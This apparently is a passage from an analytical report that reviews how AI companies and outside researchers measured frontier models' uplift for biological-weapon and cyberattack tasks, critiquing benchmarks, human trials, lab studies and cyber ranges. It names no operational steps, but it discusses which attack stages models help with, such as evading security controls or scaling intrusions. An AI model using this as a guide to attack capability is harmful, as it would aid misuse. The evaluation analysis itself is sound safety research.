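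The point about judgement is the more convincing of the two. The points virologists emphasise in discussion are weak evidence about beginners, because people who have had a skill for years easily forget how hard it was to learn. Zhang and colleagues' results support the view that models can pass on judgement. With access to models, novices raised their VCT score from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%, though they were still only answering questions on a computer.

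Laboratory evidence gives the sceptics more support. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found that only 5.2% of novices with models completed a set of core laboratory tasks, against 6.6% of those with the internet alone. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is less reassuring. It describes internal studies in which novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The model may have helped, or more determined people may have both asked more questions and worked harder.

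The strength of the argument from physical skill also depends on whom a threshold covers. OpenAI's threshold covers novices, who may never have held a pipette. Anthropic's covers people with basic technical backgrounds, who could include biology graduates with some laboratory training. Compared with novices, these people may be held back more by missing knowledge and less by a lack of physical skill. A trial with complete beginners could therefore be good evidence about OpenAI's threshold but weaker evidence about Anthropic's.

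The sceptics' other reason is that few people have access to what they would need. Virologists have pointed out that suitable laboratories are expensive to set up and run, and hard to acquire without attracting attention. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and materials. Ho and Berg agree that the companies' tests hardly cover access, but reply that many people already have access to laboratories, legally or otherwise, and that some observers doubt a full laboratory is necessary.

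The difficulty of getting into a laboratory lowers the total risk, since it stops most people whatever they know, but it does not reduce the uplift a model gives to someone who already works in one. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30,000 people have both the skills and the access, and another 300,000 have the access but lack the specialist knowledge. A model that supplied that knowledge to one in ten of the second group would double the number of capable people without giving anyone new access to a laboratory. Nobody knows whether the real figures are close to these, and question test scores cannot settle it.

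Neither reason justifies a below-threshold verdict without further evidence. Both show that a model could score high yet provide little real uplift, so a high score is ambiguous. To support the verdict, a company would have to show that a lack of physical skill or access stops the people its threshold describes, even with its model's help.

### The argument for harder tests

Luca Righetti, later a senior author on the trial by Hong and colleagues, had anticipated much of this in August 2024. He described a pattern in which a model passes a test, experts object that the test was too easy, and a harder one replaces it. Models first did well on tests of biology knowledge. Critics replied that the answers were available online, so the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) wrote questions whose answers people could not easily look up. Models matched doctoral students who had an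 hour per question. Critics then objected that knowing facts differs from fixing a failed experiment. On FutureHouse's questions about faulty procedures, the models of the time still did much worse than researchers.

Righetti worried that when models passed that test too, the result would only lead to a further objection, even though a failure would have been treated as a reason to release the model. Protecting a model's weights or delaying its release is expensive, so decision-makers could reasonably refuse to do either on weak evidence. If a model really was dangerous, there might be no test ready that could convince them.

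He proposed starting with a test so realistic that most people would accept a positive result. In his example, people without expertise would try to produce a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and half only the internet. Each would get $50,000, a secure laboratory like one an amateur might set up, and perhaps three months. Researchers and companies would agree in advance on what the results would mean, and then look for cheaper or safer versions of the test.

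Righetti recognised that people would dispute who counts as a non-expert, which virus to use, and whether a success rate of 5% would be alarming or only one as high as 50%. The result might also be hard to act on. If many people in both groups succeeded, the exercise would reveal a serious danger that restrictions on AI models would do little to reduce.

His worry proved only partly right. Within a year models were beating specialists on the VCT, and analysts still disagreed about what this meant, as he had expected. But Anthropic strengthened its protections without waiting for a convincing test, because its policy required it to act when it could not rule out the danger. Harder tests matter most when a company's rules require proof of danger before it adds protections.

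### Biology tests by 2026

Question tests remain in use, sometimes with clearer warnings. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes VCT results but describes them as a measure of relevant virology knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". It used only the questions without images, which excluded 172 of the test's 279. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study by RAND Corporation researchers, estimated which questions still separate stronger models from weaker ones. It found that many no longer do but a harder group does, and that recent models have gained most on difficult questions that may be relevant to real risks. Which questions a new model gets right may therefore be more informative than its average score.

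Testers have also moved from question tests to practical tasks. The UK AI Security Institute has models write complete laboratory procedures, marks the procedures for feasibility and has checked some of them in a real laboratory. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the first feasible procedures to late 2024. The institute also tests whether models can give useful advice from a photograph of an experiment, as a beginner might ask them to. Models first beat experts at this in mid-2025. Such advice addresses part of the argument from hands-on skill, because a beginner who can't describe a problem can show it instead.

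*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents that could run software, search the web and check their own work. The three tasks require both biology and programming, and one is to write instructions for a laboratory robot. Biologists with programming experience had up to five hours for each task, and their average scores ranged from 20% to 33%. All eight models did better than the median expert. Anthropic and OpenAI have used these tasks in their system cards.

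The researchers then tried the robot task in a laboratory with an older model, o4-mini. A human assistant photographed the equipment, told the model what was in each container and passed on error messages. The robot joined pieces of DNA in all three attempts. This is much better evidence of practical ability than a quiz score, and it shows that a machine can take over some of the handwork. But the result is narrow, because the model used a standard commercial kit for a routine procedure. The human comparison was also small, with 9 to 13 expert attempts at each task. Liu and colleagues say their tasks cover only some of the steps towards harm.

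Other tests measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) uses 542 requests to check whether a model refuses the most dangerous ones and still answers ordinary biology questions. A refusal test can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. It is useful to a company that already accepts that its model may have one and wants to know whether its safeguards work.

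By mid-2026 several companies were in that position. According to Marshall and colleagues, Anthropic applied protections equivalent to ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology. Google DeepMind still placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level. However, Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold, and the company added safeguards to both models as a precaution. The original dispute over novices therefore continues mainly about Google DeepMind's models.

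The dispute over Anthropic's verdicts now concerns a higher threshold. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Comparing the model with average specialists does little to support the second judgment, because a model could beat them all on the VCT and still be unable to do what the few best scientists do. Cai says that measuring ability beyond that of human experts will require new tools. MCNAIR's outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* highlights how much Anthropic's assessment depends on labor-intensive evaluations.

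Question tests do not resolve the uncertainty at this level either. In 2026 SecureBio tested an unreleased model on four of them, and it scored above the previous best. SecureBio also found that the model reasoned well but had blind spots on sensitive topics, and concluded that the help such a model might give to experts planning something sophisticated remained a critical concern.

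## Trials that measure help to human participants

The most direct way to measure uplift is a trial in which one group does a task with a model and a control group does it without one. Both groups typically have the internet. If researchers assign people at random, the groups should be about equally skilled and motivated, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the model. Unlike the score on a question test, the result of a trial also depends on whether people ask the model useful questions and can act on its answers.

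Critics wanted trials that measure how much a model helps human participants, but these were rare in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), an evidence sheet for its Summer 2025 Index, lists only Anthropic's, though Ho and Berg mention earlier trials with GPT-4 and Llama 3.

### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic described its trial in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The others could also use Claude, including its extended reasoning and research tool, with its safeguards removed. Anthropic hired the participants through the contracting firms SepalAI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

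| Group | Average score | Multiple of the control score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

All participants, including those with Claude, made what Anthropic calls critical failures. In an earlier round, Claude Sonnet 3.7 provided an uplift of 1.53×, as scored with Deloitte's updated rubric. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called Opus 4's performance in the trials "significantly greater" than that of Google search and earlier models.

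Anthropic had decided that uplift of at least 5×, or "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would mean significant additional risk, while uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable. It noted that a written plan is a much weaker proxy for a real attack, which also takes materials, practical skill and persistence, but it used similar thresholds anyway to be conservative. Anthropic presumably reasoned that a model helps more with writing a plan than with carrying it out, so 2.8× uplift on paper would mean less in practice.

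Both models scored below Anthropic's 2.8× mark. Anthropic still thought Opus 4 had come too close to rule out danger, which contributed to its decision to apply ASL-3 protections. This was stricter than its own mark required. Anthropic was less strict with Sonnet 4, counting the score in its favour even though the trial used an earlier version that was "likely less capable" than the one it released. It planned more testing but did not expect the results to change its verdict.

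### The fivefold mark

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman called the thresholds for this trial "absurd". His footnote gives no argument and only refers readers to his companion site, but Ho and Berg explained the problem a few days later. The control group scored 25%, so a group with a model would have to score

5 × 25% = 125%

to reach the mark for significant additional risk. Ho and Berg allowed that this could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores or the rubric. If 100% is the maximum, even perfect plans would have reached only 4×.

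The alternative mark, a raw uplift of 0.8, doesn't solve the problem. Ho and Berg guessed that Anthropic calculated it like this:

raw uplift = (score with the model − control score) ÷ score with the model

With this formula, 5× and 0.8 are the same mark, since (5 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.8. Perfect plans would have produced a raw uplift of only 0.75. Ho and Berg thought subtracting one score from the other would be more natural, but a group would then need to score 105% to reach 0.8. Neither mark can be reached with either method unless scores can exceed 100%.

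Perhaps Anthropic chose its marks before it knew how well the control group would do. If that group had scored 10%, a score of 50% would have been enough for 5×. This would explain the choice of 5×, but multiples are awkward here because they depend so heavily on the control group. Plans that average 63% would count as 2.5× against a control group that scored about 25% and 6.3× against one that scored 10%, though the plans would be equally good. A multiple makes more sense for success rates, because five times the success rate means five times as many successful attackers, whereas a rubric score of 50% doesn't mean a plan has a 50% chance of working.

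Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), published three months after the criticism, describes the trial and some of its limits but does not mention the thresholds. The closest thing to a defence came from a reader of Stein-Perlman's post, who thought very high thresholds were reasonable because existing tests require so little long-term memory and learning that good results are weak evidence about real work. That argument could justify a high threshold, but hardly one that no result can reach.

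The mistake, if it was one, probably didn't change either verdict. Anthropic treated Opus 4 as potentially dangerous even though the model was far below 5×. The mark that mattered for Sonnet 4 was 2.8×, which a group averaging 70% would have reached. The bigger problem for Sonnet 4's verdict is that Anthropic did not explain why 2.8× is acceptable and, say, 2× is not. It wrote that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model, which it did not publish in the card.

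### What groups of eight to ten can show

With so few people, one or two unusually good or bad plans can move a group's average by several points. Anthropic's ± figures could indicate how uncertain the averages are, but the card's text does not define them. They may be standard deviations, which describe how much individual scores varied, or margins of error for the averages. These are rough 95% ranges for the multiples under each reading, assuming nine people in each group:

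| Model | If ± is a standard deviation | If ± is a 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (2.53×) | 1.7× to 3.7× | 1.4× to 4.4× |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (1.70×) | 1.1× to 2.5× | 0.9× to 3.0× |

The range for Opus 4 includes 2.8× on either reading, so Anthropic was right not to be much reassured by a result slightly below that figure. The range for Sonnet 4 stays below 2.8× on the first reading but not on the second. The Sonnet 4 result could therefore be fairly good or rather weak evidence for the verdict, depending on a definition that Anthropic did not give but could have stated in one sentence.

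Both multiples also depend on the same few people in the control group. If those people were unusually good, and a typical group would have scored 18%, the multiples would be 3.5× for Opus 4 and 2.3× for Sonnet 4.

The trial was large enough to detect a big average effect, and on either reading, chance alone is unlikely to explain the 38-point gap between the control group and the group with Opus 4. But groups this small are poor at detecting rare successes, which may matter more for a weapon that could cause mass casualties. If a model enabled 5% of novices to write a workable plan, there would be a 63% chance that nobody in a group of nine managed it. Even if the true rate were 28%, that chance would be about 5%. So although everyone in the trial made critical failures, the result doesn't rule out that the model would help some novices succeed.

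Anthropic calls the trial controlled, but does not state whether it assigned people at random or whether Deloitte's markers knew which plans came from participants who had access to Claude. If the markers knew, their expectations could have affected the marks. Deloitte's staff also carried out the expert probing of both models for biological risks, so the results of the trial and the probing are not fully independent.

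### Practical work on a computer

A larger trial of the same kind would still measure planning. Ho and Berg thought physical trials were probably necessary to answer the sceptics, but warned that they could also mislead. A trial can overstate uplift if the task is too easy, or if the organisers supply equipment that a real attacker would struggle to get. It can understate uplift if participants have less determination or much less time than an attacker. Supplying equipment could also hide some uplift if the model would have helped people choose and obtain it.

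Zhang and colleagues tested more practical work, though only tasks that can be done on a computer. They recruited 57 novices for eight sets of biology tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task, either with or without models.

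With models, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4×. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). It therefore isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's multiples, which are ratios of scores. On one programming task, average scores rose from 17% to 78%.

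The models did not help on a long virology task, where novices scored 58% without them and 53% with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. This would fit the idea that models help novices largely by finding information. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so the result is weak evidence for any explanation.

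The best model working alone beat novices who used models on most of the tasks where the researchers could compare the two. The novices may have scored lower because they overruled correct answers or asked poor questions, but the result also suggests that some of their improvement came from passing on what a model had told them. That is still uplift, since someone who knows little biology can now get the answer. But the trial shares a weakness with question tests, because nobody had to make the answer work in a laboratory.

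### Novices in a laboratory

Before 2025 there was hardly any laboratory evidence. Anthropic ran a pilot in 2024 with eight people and fairly basic procedures. It found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so there was little room for a model to help. Anthropic cautiously concluded that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many people had suggested, and co-sponsored a larger study.

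That study was the trial by Hong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, funded the trial and had representatives on its advisory board, but they had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, assigned people at random and had staff judge the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

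From June to August 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience worked four hours a day on weekdays. Their five tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. After everyone had four hours of training in using AI, 77 participants worked with models and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone.

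The trial is unusually relevant to the disputed verdicts because participants could use OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 models, and Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. None of the models had safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers.

Four people with models completed all the core tasks, compared with five without. The models seemed to help with smaller parts of the work. Of the participants with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached the step.

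Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Some benefit was more likely than none, but the data are consistent with anything from a moderate reduction in success to more than a doubling.

The trial was large for the field but too small to answer its main question. The researchers had expected 19% of participants without models and 40% of those with models to complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Only about 6% of participants succeeded, and Hong and colleagues calculated that this left the trial with a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

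Uplift was smaller in the laboratory than on paper or on a computer:

| Trial and task | Without a model | With a model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: eight sets of computer tasks | about 5% | about 17% | about 3.4× |
| Anthropic: written plan, Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.5× |
| Anthropic: written plan, Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 1.7× |
| Hong and colleagues: growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25× |
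| Hong and colleagues: all core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8× |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because Anthropic reports average marks, Zhang and colleagues report accuracy rates, and Hong and colleagues report the share of people who succeeded. The cell-growing task could not have shown an uplift above 1.8×, because more than half the control group succeeded at it. Still, the pattern supports the sceptics' view that help with information does not translate easily into help with lab work.

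### Why the models helped so little

One explanation, which sceptics emphasise, is a lack of hands-on skill. Hong and colleagues found some support for this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and those with access to models found them less helpful as the weeks passed.

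But Hong and colleagues reported that the models also gave bad advice, often producing wrong DNA sequences and recommending the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported a new analysis, by SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, of the participants' conversations. It concluded that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle, because wrong advice was frequent. It also concluded that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

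If novices failed mainly because they lacked manual skill, a better model would help them only slightly more. If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, uplift should grow as models improve, and the 2025 result will soon be out of date. The new analysis makes the second explanation more plausible, but it doesn't show that accurate advice leads to more successes. To find that out, researchers would have to repeat the trial with newer models.

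SecureBio's scientists also doubt that inexperience is much protection. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak argued that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. In the trial, more than half of the participants without models learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners. This gives the argument some support, but very few participants completed all the core tasks, which is evidence against it. If beginners can learn the basics from the internet, the overall danger is greater but a model has less to add, so their success does not show that a model gives large uplift.

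### What the trials imply for the 2025 verdicts

The laboratory trial gives some support to the companies that declared their mid-2025 models below the threshold. Stein-Perlman had questioned OpenAI's verdict on o3. In the trial, novices who could use o3 and its main rivals for eight weeks, without safety classifiers, did not complete the core tasks more often than those without access. The trial can't isolate the effect of any one model, because participants switched between them. But if the whole set gave little help, o3 or Sonnet 4 alone probably would not have given these participants much more.

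The trial also bears on Anthropic's threshold, which the company illustrates with people who have undergraduate degrees in science or engineering. About 80% of the participants were undergraduates. Half of all participants came from biological fields, and another third came from other scientific or technical fields. They were close to the people Anthropic had in mind, though they had very little hands-on laboratory experience.

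It is less clear whether the result would count as the "strong evidence" that Anthropic's policy requires. The top of the estimated range for a typical task, 2.62×, is below the 2.8× that Anthropic considered acceptable. But the 2.8× figure came from a threat analysis for a whole attack, while the estimate covers separate tasks with the materials provided. Hong and colleagues also warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A more skilled user might get more help from the same models. For example, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image for a model to analyse.

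The trial also can't show that the companies had good reasons at the time. They announced the disputed verdicts before it began, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. A company can reach a correct verdict on poor evidence, as may well have happened with o3. The result doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to protect Opus 4 either, because that decision depended on what the company could rule out in May 2025.

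Trials with human participants can fall behind the models that future verdicts will cover. Participants in the laboratory trial gained access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end, and by the time the paper appeared, its title had to specify "mid-2025" models. Even the quicker kind of trial did not become routine, and the Winter 2025 Index found no new one in Anthropic's latest round of testing. Ho and Berg had suggested holding the more demanding trials at regular intervals, such as every six months, rather than for every release. A company would then have to argue that each model released between trials was no more helpful than the last one tested.

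Trials also become harder to run as the thresholds rise. Testing novices can't show much about whether a model such as Claude Mythos 5.1 could replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. Specialists would be the most informative participants, but they are scarce and expensive, so even a trial the size of Anthropic's first one could be difficult to fill.

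## Cyber exercises as evidence about real attacks

Hacking is easier to test than biology in one respect, because a company can set up a few computers and let the model attack them. Hands-on skill and laboratory access hardly matter. The main doubt is whether results against a practice target predict what a model could do to a real company's network.

### Puzzles and practice networks

The companies relied mainly on two kinds of test for their 2025 cyber verdicts. The simpler kind is the capture-the-flag challenge. OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, from February 2025, describes using more than 100 public challenges to test deep research, a model that answers questions by searching the internet. The challenges involved breaking into a web application, taking a program apart, defeating an encryption scheme or finding an input that makes software misbehave. An in-house expert sorted them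 into high-school, college and professional levels. The model had standard hacking tools, and a challenge counted as solved if the model found the flag at least once in 12 attempts.

The other kind is the range, a simulated network in which the model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. OpenAI introduced two ranges in April 2025 to test o3 and o4-mini. The harder one imitated a small online retailer. The model started with access to one machine and had to get through several others to reach sensitive data in cloud storage. Each step used a known technique, but in the standard version nobody told the model where the weaknesses were or in what order to use them.

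| | Capture-the-flag challenge | Range | Real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One well-defined problem, often with a hint | Several stages that the model must put in order | Several stages, with many irrelevant details |
| Weakness | The solver knows there is one | The designers usually plant a route | There may be none that the attacker can find |
| Defenders | None | Usually none | May notice and respond |

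OpenAI itself listed most of these differences between its challenges and real operations. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that its ranges have lacked active defenders, defensive software and penalties for setting off alerts.

The lack of defenders in an exercise can greatly raise a model's success rate. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a model succeeds at each step 60% of the time. With one try at each step, it completes the attack about 8% of the time. With three tries at each, that rises to about 72%. Defenders who react to the first failed try would keep the success rate near 8%, while a test on an undefended range would give a result closer to 72%.

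### Did OpenAI's models fail the professional challenges?

OpenAI said it placed o3 and o4-mini below its High threshold because neither could "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level challenges and neither could complete a cyber range unless OpenAI supplied part of the attack code.

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman replied that deep research had solved 70% of the professional challenges without using the internet, and that OpenAI did not say what score would indicate danger. The figures in OpenAI's two cards are more complicated:

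| Model | High school | College | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research, without browsing | 82% | 55% | 47% |
| Deep research, with browsing | 92% | 91% | 70% |
| o3, without browsing | 89% | 68% | 59% |
| o4-mini, without browsing | 80% | 55% | 41% |

The 70% in OpenAI's text is for deep research with browsing. Stein-Perlman may have taken his figure from a chart for an earlier version of the model, before OpenAI added its safety measures. OpenAI had adjusted that version's settings to improve its results without browsing.

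The hacking challenges were public, and OpenAI's deep research model sometimes found the answers online. When OpenAI removed those attempts, the model's single-attempt success rate on professional challenges fell from 29.6% to 17.7%. OpenAI concluded that browsing mostly helped the model find hints and solutions and may not have made it a better hacker.

Stein-Perlman also mistakenly compared a score from one card with a verdict from another, since the phrase "sufficiently succeed" described o3 and o4-mini. His complaint still holds, because o3 solved 59% of the professional challenges and a reader cannot tell why this was insufficient. OpenAI had also rated deep research below High when it scored 70%, so the threshold was either higher than that or depended on something else.

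But he did not address OpenAI's second, stronger reason. o3 and o4-mini failed the retailer range in all 30 attempts, even when OpenAI gave them a rough plan. If a model fails 30 times out of 30, its true success rate is probably below about 10%. They also failed a much easier range with only two machines, although o4-mini reached every milestone before the final exploit. A model that can't complete a simple attack with known techniques is unlikely to break into a well-defended company by itself.

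Outside testing supported the same conclusion. Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. That conclusion addressed uplift more directly than OpenAI's own tests did, but Pattern Labs based it on what the model did on its own, not on a trial with human attackers.

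### Anthropic's missing range scores

Anthropic, which had no formal cyber threshold, concluded that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 "do not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities" in cybersecurity. It used challenges on websites, encryption and software flaws partly to judge lesser dangers such as ransomware. Its "key indicators for catastrophic risk" were two sets of tests on networks.

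The first set had one easy challenge and three medium ones. Opus 4 solved the easy one and one of the medium ones, while Sonnet 4 solved only the easy one. Stein-Perlman says that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released a few months earlier, had solved none. The second set had three ranges with 25 to 50 machines each. The model attacked them through a harness, software that supplies some of the know-how of human experts. Anthropic considered these ranges its most realistic test of autonomous attacks, but reported only that Opus 4 achieved "generally higher performance" than Sonnet 3.7 on all three. It did not test Sonnet 4 on them.

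Stein-Perlman pointed out that Sonnet 3.7 had passed two of the three ranges and inferred that Opus 4 must have done very well. That seems likely, but Opus 4 did not necessarily pass all three. It may have succeeded more often on two of them and got further into the third without finishing. Anthropic could have settled this by publishing the three scores. Even three passes would not have shown that Opus 4 could attack a network unaided, because the harness did part of the work.

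Anthropic had also written that the network challenges resemble real networks closely enough to make "any success significant". Opus 4 then succeeded at two of them, but Anthropic did not explain why its conclusion still held.

In Anthropic's highest-risk scenario, a model would let poorly resourced states operate like the most capable government hackers. Opus 4 failed two of the three medium challenges, which take a person roughly one and a half to four hours, despite having 30 attempts at each. This suggests that it was far from that level, but the evidence is thin because there were only four challenges. If they were a random sample of similar problems, two successes in four would be compatible with a model that could solve anywhere from 7% to 93% of such problems.

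In July 2025, a month after Stein-Perlman's post, Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* supplied some of the missing reasoning. It reported that Opus 4 was much better than its predecessors at multi-step attacks but still struggled to keep to a long plan when it met unexpected obstacles. This is a more useful defence of the verdict than the scores alone, because it identifies an ability that a serious attack requires and the model lacked.

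The totals are also hard to reconcile. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy*, an account of the same testing, reports that Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 challenges and Sonnet 4 solved 25. The five matching categories in Anthropic's card also add up to 31 and 25 successes, but out of 58 challenges. Opus 4 therefore solved either 65% or 53%, depending on which total is right. The difference probably didn't affect the verdict, but it is large for anyone comparing models.

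### Google DeepMind's early warning

Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind reported that a model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyber capabilities. Passing it meant that a revised version of the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, might reach the critical level within a few months. The model apparently passed the threshold by solving 4 of the 12 hardest challenges in a new set. Google DeepMind considered these challenges representative of real situations, and judged that the model was below the critical level because it still struggled with most of them.

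Stein-Perlman found these results the most reassuring of the three. A warning that is meant to go off early does not show that a model is dangerous, and a low score on hard, realistic challenges is better evidence of safety than a middling score on easier ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed two-thirds of the challenges that most resembled real attacks, while o3 solved more than half of OpenAI's professional challenges and Anthropic gave no score for its most realistic test.

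The reassurance was still limited, partly because there were only twelve challenges. By the same calculation as for Opus 4, a model that solved four of them might be able to solve anywhere from 10% to 65% of similar ones. The score could also have been too low. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded that Anthropic allowed 30 attempts at each challenge and OpenAI 12, but found no mention of repeated attempts from Google DeepMind. Stein-Perlman suspected that better software around the model would have raised its score, as had happened when outsiders repeated some of Meta's cyber tests. His view that the reported results were low enough therefore depended on Google DeepMind having tested the model properly.

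### Necessary but not sufficient

The companies make two general arguments in defence of these tests. Anthropic argued that a model unable to exploit software flaws is unlikely to carry out an attack or help experts much, and that consistent success at such challenges is "likely a minimum requirement" for being useful in real operations. OpenAI argued that success is not enough, because a model that solves isolated puzzles may be unable to coordinate a complex operation. It gave this as a reason why releasing deep research did not pose a significant risk to the public.

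Both claims are plausible, but the first uses the challenges to rule out a skill, so it supports a below-threshold verdict only when a model fails them. Opus 4 solved five of Anthropic's nine challenges on exploiting software, including four of the five easy ones, so it clearly had some of the skill. Anthropic did not say how many successes would count as consistent success.

Once a model does fairly well on cyber exercises, the company needs other evidence that it is below the threshold, as with the biology questions. OpenAI's cyber ranges provided some, since o3 could solve many separate puzzles but could not combine the steps of an attack. The evidence on avoiding detection was less reassuring, because o3 succeeded in 51% of its attempts at Pattern Labs' challenges on evading security controls.

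The first claim is also weaker when a person does part of the work. Many attacks begin with a deceptive email or a stolen password, and a model can write a convincing email without knowing how to exploit software. One reader of Stein-Perlman's post said that Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown flaws in real software, and that he was reporting some. He gave no details, so this is only an anecdote. If he is right, Sonnet 4 was already useful to a skilled person even though it solved only three of Anthropic's nine exploit challenges.

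OpenAI's own results point to the same gap. When it gave o3 and o4-mini part of the code for the attack on the retailer, they completed it fairly reliably. OpenAI's best reply would be that someone who can write that code may not need much help. But an experienced attacker could still use a model to repeat an attack on many targets, and the threshold OpenAI adopted in April 2025 was about removing bottlenecks to "scaling cyber operations". Tests of a model working alone provide little evidence about that kind of help.

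### SaferAI's attempt to turn scores into risk

Even a good test doesn't show how much harm a given score implies. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, most of whom worked at SaferAI, tried to estimate this for one part of an attack. They complained that companies' risk scorecards do not translate measurements into estimates of real-world harm, and that no existing cyber benchmark links particular scores to particular threats.

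In their scenario, a criminal group sends carefully targeted emails to get into a large American company, installs malware, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The researchers divided this into six components: the number of groups, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each of three successive stages, and the damage from a successful attack. They studied only the stage at which the group creates and installs malware. Professional forecasters had estimated a 25% chance of success at this stage without a language model.

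To connect this figure to test scores, the researchers used Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Cybench measures each challenge's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five challenges with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the criminals' chance of success with help from a model that could solve that challenge but nothing harder. Each expert wrote down an estimate, discussed it in one of two groups and then revised it.

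| Help available to the criminals | Estimated chance of creating and installing malware |
|---|---|
| No language model | 25% |
| Models available at the time, such as o1 | 30–35% |
| A model that solves the hardest challenges | 40–65% |

If nothing else in the scenario changed, expected damage under these estimates would rise by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 with the models of the time, and by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 with a model that had saturated Cybench. Google DeepMind's February 2025 threshold for high-impact attacks was a tenfold reduction in cost. If each attempt costs the same, raising the success rate by a factor of 2.6 cuts the cost per successful attack by a factor of 2.6, well short of ten. But a model could also help with the emails and with moving through the network afterwards, and gains at several stages multiply. The estimates therefore don't show that a model that saturates Cybench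 would be below the threshold.

The numbers are also fragile. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood, which left three people in one group and two in the other. The experts had about 15 minutes for each challenge. Some experts noticed an inclination to raise their estimate with each one, because the challenges came in order of difficulty.

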